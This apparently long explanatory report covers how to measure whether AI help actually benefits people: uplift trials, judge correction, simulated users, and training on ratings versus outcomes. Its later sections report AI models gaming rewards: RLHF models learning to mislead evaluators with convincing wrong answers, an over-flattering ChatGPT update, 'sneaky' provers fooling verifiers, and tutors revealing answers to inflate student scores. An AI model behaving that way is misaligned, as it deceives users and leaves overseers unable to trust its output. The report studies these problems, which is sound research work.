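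The pooled analysis of the 21 steps favors a modest benefit, but it is weaker evidence than it may look. The steps are not independent, because people who completed a late step had also completed the earlier ones. The team also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. A person can get further with AI without becoming more likely to finish, so partial progress can't replace the main outcome if finishing is what matters.

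### Why it is getting harder to keep a group without AI

Measuring uplift requires people who work without the AI, and fewer people will now agree to do so. METR had this problem when it tried to update its 2025 trial of developers with a new experiment, which had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR mainly blames developers' higher expectations of AI. One developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The new experiment also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made recruitment harder.

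Another developer admitted to holding back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 4 hours either way and one of these 20-hour tasks. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32%. If the developer holds back the 20-hour task, the experiment will measure no saving.

Even the tasks people submit may go unfinished. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. Timing the tasks was also difficult, because developers often did other work while an AI agent was running.

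METR is considering several other designs, each with its own drawbacks. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to take part. Giving everyone the same task would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but the task might not resemble their real work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and differences between developers would add noise.

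Other experimenters struggle to keep AI out of the control group. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial in which people tried to reproduce research results with or without an AI agent. People without the agent could search the web, but they had to add "-ai" to every Google query to hide the AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the network and on participants' laptops, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to study.

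Cheating in the control group raises the cost of a trial because it shrinks the measured effect. If 35% of the control group use AI, as in Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, and benefit as much as the AI group, a true 5-point effect would measure as about 3.3 points, and the experimenter would need about 2.4 times as many people to detect it. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest locked-down laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty at the end so people can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

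Developers also replace models faster than researchers can finish trials. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. Participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models. StudentBench took only two months, but newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were out by the time its results appeared. Northcutt and colleagues give this rapid turnover as one reason for not following students for longer, although a school would care more about what students remember months later.

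A benchmark can be rerun on a new model overnight, but a trial needs new participants, who may have become better at using AI in the meantime. Models also sometimes change without notice. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept. Access to fixed versions would solve that problem, but the results would still go out of date.

An old trial is therefore most useful for questions whose answers are likely to hold after the model is replaced, such as whether students learn more from hints than from full solutions. Better models don't guarantee better results on an unaided test, because a student who copies answers may learn as little from an AI that is always right as from one that makes mistakes.

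### Getting more from fewer people

Experimenters can reduce noise by giving each person both kinds of help, on different tasks and in random order. A strong solver then does well with both, so her skill cancels out of the comparison. In the earlier example with ten tasks each, if everyone benefits equally from the better help, this design needs about 260 people in total, compared with 560 in two separate groups. It suits tests of decisions or finished work more than tests of learning, because what a student learns from the first tutor also affects her results with the second.

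When each person can receive only one kind of help, the experimenter can measure skill beforehand and adjust for it. If the earlier and later scores correlate at r, the adjustment multiplies both the variance and the number of people needed by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves them. But the extra test takes up to 47 minutes per student in StudentBench.

Partial credit also makes each person's result more informative. If ability follows a bell curve and half of people pass, recording only passes and failures requires about 1.6 times as many people as recording exact scores. If only 6.6% pass, as in the laboratory trial, it requires about 3.7 times as many. Researchers should choose the scored steps in advance and check that completing them makes people more likely to finish the task.

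These methods can be combined, but they can't make a comparison reliable when each item has only a handful of attempts, which was the problem with the plans on Planorama.

### Using a few outcome tests to correct many ratings

Developers can also collect cheap ratings of everything and run outcome tests on a random sample. A method called *prediction-powered inference* uses the sample to measure how far the ratings are off, then corrects the overall average:

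corrected estimate = average rating of everything − average of (rating − outcome) in the sample

Suppose an AI judge labels 80% of 10,000 explanations as helpful. The developer picks 300 at random and gives each one to a person with a problem to solve. The judge had labelled 78% of these as helpful, but only 62% of the people succeeded. The judge's rate is therefore 16 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 80 − 16, or 64%.

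The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it saves money only if the judge also predicts which explanations will work. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected estimate, which can be written as

variance = p(1 − p)/N + [d − (p − θ)²]/m

Here p is the share of explanations the judge labels helpful, θ is the true success rate, and d is how often the judge and the outcome disagree. N is the number of explanations that only the judge has assessed, and m is the number with outcome tests. An estimate from the 300 outcome tests alone would typically be off by 2.8 points. The correction reduces this error to about 2.2 points if the judge and the outcome disagree 16% of the time. If they disagree 32% of the time, the correction increases the error to about 3.2 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

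Disagreement at that level is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's votes on 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. Newer versions of the method avoid the loss by giving a poor judge less weight. With the best weight, a judge that disagrees with the outcome 32% of the time makes 300 outcome tests about as informative as 325, and one that disagrees 16% of the time makes them about as informative as 540.

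Most of this work corrects AI judges with human labels rather than outcome tests. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), for instance, applies this correction to search rankings and tries it on a live product comparison. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to leaderboards that use incoming votes to choose which models to compare next. The same calculation works when the trusted measurement is whether a person succeeded, but each measurement costs more.

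That makes it important to choose the sample well. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes versions that test more of the cases where the judge's grade is uncertain and account for what each kind of measurement costs. It also warns that the usual confidence intervals become unreliable when the trusted sample is small. A developer would also need a new sample for each new model, because a judge that overrates one model by 16 points may overrate a more persuasive writer by 30.

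Companies could also get outcome data from product launches. They often release a new tool to some users before others, and if they pick the order at random, the users still waiting form a control group at little extra cost. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called such launches a big opportunity. But the comparison lasts only until everyone has the tool, and the company has to be willing to share the data. Replacing the human recipients with AI models is cheaper still, but it helps only if the models succeed and fail with the same help as people do.

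## Whether AI models can replace human recipients in the test

A *simulated recipient* is an AI model that takes the person's place in an outcome test. It reads the summary, studies with the tutor or asks the chatbot for help, and the experimenter scores what it does next. The main attraction is the price. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared real and simulated students in maths tutoring and reported that a conversation cost $5.33 with a person and 9 cents with a model. A developer can also rerun the test overnight after changing the tutor.

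A model, unlike a person, can take the same test with and without the help and remember nothing of the first attempt, so simulation seems to remove the need for random assignment. But this measures how much the help improves the model's performance, which matters only if people gain from the same help.

### Readers, students and users

The first recipients that researchers simulated were readers of summaries. SUMMAC's evaluators had checked by hand which questions a summary answered. *A Semantic QA-Based Approach for Text Summarization Evaluation* (2017) instead used a question-answering program whose only source of knowledge was the summary. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth also automated the question-writing in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020).

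The method starts with a summary written by a person, which might say that several churches in Baghdad have been attacked. A program picks out a noun phrase, "several churches," and a language model writes a question with that phrase as its answer, "What has been attacked in Baghdad?" Another model reads only the new summary and either answers the question or reports that the summary has no answer. The new summary's score is the share of questions this second model gets right.

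When Deutsch and colleagues ranked 16 summarising programs this way, the correlation with experts' ratings was 0.91, compared with 0.62 for the simplest version of ROUGE. For individual summaries of the same article, the correlation was only 0.29, partly because the scoring often failed to recognise correct answers. In one case the expected answer was "The February assassination," and the model answered with the killing of Lebanon's former prime minister, the same event in different words. Such errors tend to cancel out over many summaries. But the researchers, like Lin before them, tested their score only against people's ratings, not against what readers learned.

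*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used models as simulated students. A "teacher" model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and an explanation highlighted the 10% of words that had supposedly mattered most. One student model learned to predict the teacher's labels from reviews with highlights, and another learned from the same reviews without them. Both then predicted the teacher's labels for new reviews without highlights. The uplift is how much more often the student trained with highlights matched the teacher than the other student did.

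Taking the explanations away before the test prevents a simple kind of cheating. For example, an explanation could highlight the opening words of every positive review and the words just after them in every negative one. Anyone who saw the highlights could then tell whether a review was positive or negative without learning anything about film reviews. After training on 2,000 reviews, student models matched the teacher model 92.6% of the time without highlights and 88.3% with these highlights. The best highlights, based on how strongly the teacher weighted each word, raised the figure to 95.2%.

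That ranking did not clearly carry over to people. Thirty people each studied 40 highlighted reviews and then predicted the teacher's labels for 20 more. Those who studied the top-ranked kind of highlights got 69% right, and those who saw random words highlighted got 75%. With about ten people in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

Many simulated recipients now converse with the assistant being tested. The experimenter privately gives a model its instructions, for example an order number and the task of returning a lamp. The model writes the first message, then takes turns with the assistant until the model ends the conversation. A program then checks the outcome, such as whether the return appears in the shop's database, or a model rates the assistant.

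### Simulated users in tutoring and writing

Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on maths problems or documents with nine AI assistants and then rated the assistants. They also had GPT-4o play the user with the same assistants and, in a separate step, rate them. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the GPT-4o playing the user was given a profile of a real user, with details such as message length and how the person gave feedback.

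These profiles came from the human conversations, which cost about $10,000 to collect, so a developer starting on a new task would first have to pay people for conversations. The result for documents is also weaker than it looks, because people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two Phi-3 models. The correlation compares 27 averages, one for each combination of assistant and document type. If people ranked the Phi-3 models last for every type, a simulator that did the same and ordered the rest at random would still reach a correlation of about 0.52.

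Profiles also helped the simulator match real students on whether they solved the problem. No simulator could match them perfectly, because people given the same help get different results. In 12 of the 34 cases where two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, only one got the right answer.

### Simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The tasks came from τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents. Both the people and the simulators played customers from written instructions and dealt with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

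Simulated customers were easier to serve. Many gave a full name, email address and order number straight away, where a real customer might say only that she needed help with a return. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in other ways too:

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

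Simulators also rated the experience more highly than people did. Ratings from GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined in detail, exceeded people's by 55% of the scale's length for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall quality. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's.

Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, ratings and task outcomes into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The part of the index that matters most for an outcome test measures how far the agent's success rate with each simulator was from its rate with people, across tasks sorted by difficulty. The average gap was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-4o's writing style was among the least human, so a simulator can produce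 fairly realistic outcomes even if it writes nothing like a customer.

Making simulators sound more human is difficult. *AutoSim* (2026) describes a simulated search user that wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. After every change to the simulator's instructions, a program could still tell its messages from real ones. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

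Another approach is to train a model on real users' messages. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), assistants score considerably lower when tested with such models. But a lower score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent also did worse with the four specialised simulators they tested than with people, and they attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions.

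In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed in all five. The agent's simulated success rate was therefore 50% overall, close to its 45.2% with Americans. However, the agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had completed in 60% of simulated runs.

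Even a perfect simulator would produce some of this mismatch. A task that succeeds one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed every time by chance. Chance can't explain the differences between groups of people, who all drew from the same 18 tasks. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on the simulated success rate of 50% would not have seen that the agent served the second group worse.

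The agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. More runs can't remove this kind of error. With 10,000 conversations, the margin of error for one simulator would be about 1 point, but the score could still differ by more than that from the agent's score with real customers.

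Simulation can also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. In the human conversations, the customer was usually at fault, for example by misunderstanding something or doing only part of what the task required. The agent may need to get better at noticing and handling such mistakes, but developers will rarely see them in simulation.

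### Whether simulators respond to changes in the help

A simulator can measure uplift only if its scores change about as much as people's do when the help changes. Matching people's average score is not enough. If people get 55% of questions right with one explanation and 65% with another, a simulator that gets 60% right with both matches their average but can't show which explanation is better.

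Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried to reproduce a study called Rel-A.I. with simulated users. In the original, 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's," and chose between using the answer and looking it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects. Averaged over the subjects, people and two of the larger models chose to use the answer this often:

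| Wording of the answer | People | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Moderately confident | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| Unsure | 9% | 11% | 0% |

Both models relied more on confident answers, as people did, but the effect was less than half as large. Mistral Small came closest to people overall, but its reliance rates for each subject and wording were still off by 22.5 percentage points on average. The errors were not all in the same direction. Phi 3.5 mini, a smaller model that chose between the words "rely" and "look up," relied on 77% of the unsure answers.

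The simulators were less useful for comparing subjects, where the differences in people's rates were small. Mistral Small's estimates of these differences were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have been off by 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu calculate that a repeat with 50 new people would be off by about 3.5. They tested only open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. Their human data were also limited to published averages and did not include each person's choices.

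*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested newer models on 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the user had stated a position and the assistant had either challenged or endorsed it. Huang compared the user's actual next message with one that a simulator wrote at the same point, and an AI judge decided which messages pushed back.

| Pushed back after | A challenge | An endorsement |
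|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (about 200 conversations) | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Luna pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with the user. When challenged, it often restated its request instead of pushing back. Counting the restatements that were really insistence as pushback would close about half of the gap with real users. Opus responded to disagreement somewhat more strongly than people did, but it pushed back about twice as often as they did overall.

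Luna's replies depended more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a position that was judged wrong, Luna disputed it 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was mistaken. A developer who used this simulator to test whether wrong advice misleads people would probably greatly underestimate the harm.

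### Why a simulated recipient can fail

The most obvious fault of a model as a recipient is that it is too capable. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils who had taken reading tests. The pupils whose results served as the standard got 68.7% of the questions right. Six models, told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, got between 95.6% and 98.5%, and within each model family the more capable model matched the pupils less closely. A recipient that already scores 97% can't improve by the 4 points that Google's researchers measured for simplified texts.

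Balog and Bakken then limited the models' memory. A model read the text and noted up to four facts, then answered from its notes without the text. With the best model, this cut the gap between simulated and real average scores from 28.5 points to 3.1. But the simulated pupils still struggled with different questions from the real ones. The correlation between how hard each question was for simulated and real pupils was 0.30, compared with about 0.90 between two halves of the real pupils. Random guessing gave a correlation of 0.41, presumably because questions with more possible answers are harder for everyone. A test writer using the simulated pupils to find confusing questions would have picked many of the wrong ones.

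A model also reads everything it receives. People in the Oxford study of medical advice often missed the right condition in a chatbot's reply, but a simulated patient won't overlook an item on a list out of worry or haste. Models don't tire either, so a simulated pupil that politely answers every question would hide the fact that LearnLM tends to ask too many.

The recipient may also share the helper's blind spots, especially if both are versions of the same model. It may understand an ambiguous instruction exactly as the helper meant it, or accept a false claim because it learned the same falsehood in training. This would make unclear help look clear and could hide mistakes that a person with different knowledge would catch. Pruthi and colleagues point out that, in an extreme case, an explanation listing all of the teacher's internal numbers would let a student model copy the teacher perfectly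 but would mean nothing to a person.

Finally, many copies of one model vary less than a group of people does. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that 24 simulators fell far short of the variety of real users in coding and writing tasks. Combining two simulators with different habits is one way to narrow that gap.

### Which uses the evidence supports

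Simulated recipients usually have more knowledge than people and give up less easily, so their failures tend to be more informative than their successes. If a strong model can't answer a question from a summary or follow a plan, most people will probably have trouble too. A developer can use such tests to discard bad help before paying anyone to try it, as long as someone checks the scoring on a sample of the failures. A pass is weaker evidence that the help will work for people. On Planorama, where the human results were noisy, the plan that worked better for an AI agent was also the one that worked better for people only somewhat more often than chance.

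Simulators are also reasonable for comparing assistants that differ a lot. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every subject. If people's results change the ranking, the developer should not trust the simulated ranking.

The evidence doesn't support using simulators to estimate how much help improves what recipients can do, or to choose between two similar kinds of help. Changing the simulated customer moved the agent's score by 9 points, while the best and worst AI tutors in StudentBench differed by only about 4. Simulators also can't show how well help works for a particular group unless someone has compared them with people from that group.

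A developer who wants to rely on simulated scores should first run a randomised test with people, using several kinds of help and a condition with no help. The simulator then takes the same test, and the developer compares both the average scores and the uplift from each kind of help. To judge how large the simulator's errors are, the developer checks them against how closely a second group of people reproduces the first group's results, and against the errors from simply assuming that help makes no difference. Mistral Small failed both checks when Wang and Hu used it to compare subjects.

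This test should use people whose data did not shape the simulator's instructions or profiles, because a simulator can be adjusted until it fits almost any fixed set of results. The developer also needs to repeat it for new tasks and new groups of users, and whenever the model behind the simulator changes.

After that, the developer can use a sample of human results to correct the simulated scores, as with the AI judges described earlier. This may not greatly reduce the number of human tests needed, because that depends on how well the simulation predicts individual results, and even two people with the same tutor and the same problem often get different results.

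## What happens when models are trained on ratings or on outcomes

A score that ranks finished models well can become misleading once developers train a model to raise it. This is a case of Goodhart's law. A grader scores the answers a model already gives, while training pushes the model toward whichever answers score highest, including any that score well for the wrong reason.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a model's answers are correct and people approve 80% of those. Another 39.9% are plainly wrong, and people approve 20% of them. The last 0.1% are wrong but so convincing that people always approve. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In an idealised version, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

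new probability ∝ old probability × e^(approval / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets training push harder towards approval.

| | Correct answers | Convincing wrong answers | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.1% | 56% |
| β = 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 80% |
| β = 0.05 | 92% | 8% | 82% |
| β = 0.02 | 3% | 97% | 99% |

Light training on ratings makes the model far more accurate, because approval is usually a good guide to whether an answer is correct. With much more training, approval keeps rising but accuracy collapses. A developer who compared ratings with correct answers before training would probably have missed the problem, since only one answer in a thousand was wrong but convincing.

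Outcome tests have the same weakness if a model can raise the recipient's score without giving useful help.

### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people. They trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs.

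For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

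| | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers had become more convincing.

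The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, yet the evaluator caught only the untrained model's mistake. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less.

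Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training setup made this result much more likely than it would be in practice. They had planned to build on the experiment but found serious problems in its code.

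The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during training the model was given only the first 482. The critics had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 88% did not contain enough information to settle the question. The model therefore could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model, which was never given the passage, could not have recognised it. When the critics repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

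They then repaired the version that used Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original.

When the critics kept the other changes but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages account for most of the improvement. In their repeat of the original training, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall in this version, so the new model or the new instructions must have prevented that. The critics did not test which.

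The original researchers replied that flawed supervision was part of their design. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long passage either, and that many companies shorten texts during training. They had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. They accepted that people can disagree about where unintended deception begins.

Their reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. A hurried rater is a realistic problem, but a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read the text. The paper also mentioned neither restriction.

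The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers more often than before. Even if they did, they might be better off. Suppose people approved 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% after, as in the original study. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved would fall from about 24% to 20%.

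The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward was based on two easy tests rather than people's ratings, so the result is better evidence about training on a weak test than about ordinary RLHF.

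The experiment still shows that real people can become worse at spotting a model's mistakes after the model is trained on a poor reward. It doesn't show how often this happens when the model has what it needs to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say the problem has already appeared in a commercial product trained on users' feedback.

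### An over-agreeable ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

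Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery then, and it trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts.

That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers, and usage patterns. The clicks were used both to train the model and to check the result. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, training on clicks will produce more flattery, and a trial that counts clicks will show an improvement. The expert testers noticed something because they judged the model differently.

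OpenAI published no figures and had made several changes at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the clicks contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But a user may take weeks to discover that advice was bad, and few will go back to rate it.

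### Showing raters the consequences first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoid the wait by simulating what happens next. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows in a shopping task:

1. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot can see the features of three televisions and the customer can't, so she has to ask.
2. After the conversation, a simulated customer buys one of the televisions or none.
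3. A language model simulates the result, such as the buyer finding out that her new television is not 8K.
4. An evaluator sees the result and then compares this conversation with another.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to talk as it did in the conversation the evaluator preferred.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The television has a 20% chance of being suitable, but the chatbot persuades her that the chance is 90%. Before she finds out, the purchase seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is better than the 0 she would get if an honest chatbot talked her out of it. On average, the purchase is actually worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so an evaluator who sees the results will favor the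 honest chatbot.

The simulation doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulation's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its score by giving her false hopes. But it could still learn to recommend the kinds of product that the simulation overrates.

The team trained one chatbot on ratings a language model gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings a language model gave with hindsight. They then recruited 200 people to play customers in ten shopping scenarios, with half using each chatbot.

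| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers choosing to return the item | 64% | 23% |

People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. They liked it as much as other people liked the hindsight chatbot, so a leaderboard based on immediate ratings would have ranked the two about equal. People who gave the hindsight chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to make better decisions, but the team found no significant link of that kind for the other chatbot. This is what one would expect if training on immediate ratings had made those ratings less informative.

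These results come from a simple task. Each customer had one clear requirement, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and the result was known as soon as the customer bought something. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated result may not be enough where consequences unfold in many stages, as they do after career advice.

### Correct answers that people can't check

Developers can avoid rewarding persuasion by rewarding only correct answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems, without rewarding solutions for being easy to follow. The model got more answers right, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

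The team then added a much smaller model, the verifier, to the training to act as a reader. The large model, the prover, earned a reward for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions, then trained the prover against it.

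Without the sneaky role, the verifier would see few deliberate attempts to fool it. Another test used a prover whose only goal was to convince the verifier. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, the prover could still win approval with mostly wrong answers until the fifth round. With a verifier ten times larger than that, it could do so only until the second round.

People checked the helpful solutions more quickly and accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax." People seemed to get worse at catching the sneaky solutions, although the researchers warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

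The method needed known answers, and its success depended on the verifier's size. Training was unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, and the verifier did not become harder to fool when the two were the same size.

### Tutors that earn rewards when students succeed

More recent work rewards a tutor for what its student can do. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the student. It used 10,000 maths problems with eight conversations for each, so one pass takes 80,000 conversations. With human students, a pass would cost about $426,000, based on the SimulatorArena study's cost of $5.33 per conversation.

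After each conversation, the simulated student tried the same problem several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of right answers. The tutor soon found the easy way to raise it:

| Penalty for poor teaching | Rise in student's success (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
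| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The penalty applied whenever an AI judge objected to the conversation, for example because the tutor had revealed the answer. If the penalty is too small, a tutor can score higher by revealing the answer than by teaching. With a penalty of 0.5, a tutor that reveals the answer and whose student then succeeds 100% of the time still scores 0.5, more than the 0.45 for a tutor that withholds the answer and whose student succeeds 45% of the time. Some tutors trained with low penalties gave the answer away in pieces, by asking questions such as "2+3=?"

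Success right after the conversation was also a doubtful measure of teaching. Google's LearnLM 2.0, which almost never gave away a solution, raised it by only 4.3 points, yet real pupils in UK schools learned well from a version of LearnLM that human tutors supervised. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues themselves say that a later test on new problems would be the true measure of learning.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, came closer to such a test. Their simulated student takes it on a new problem that needs the same method, and can see its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's. The reward is based on

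gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

so going from 40% to 70% counts the same as going from 80% to 90%. The researchers measure success before the conversation begins, so the tutor can't lower the starting point to make the gain look bigger.

The tutor still gave away solutions after these changes. In one version, it did so in 61% of conversations, and the student's gain was 0.23. When the researchers gave no reward for conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution or made a factual mistake, it gave away the solution in 31%, and the gain was 0.25. The student did about equally well whether it had worked out the solution or copied it, probably because it could still see anything it had copied into its own messages during the test.

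In the Turkish experiment, real students seem to have copied answers from GPT Base and then did worse on the exam. A simulated student with its notes in view doesn't have to remember or understand anything, so its score doesn't show whether it learned or just copied. The ban on giving away solutions therefore came from the researchers' view of good teaching, and they had to add an AI judge's rating to the outcome test to enforce it.

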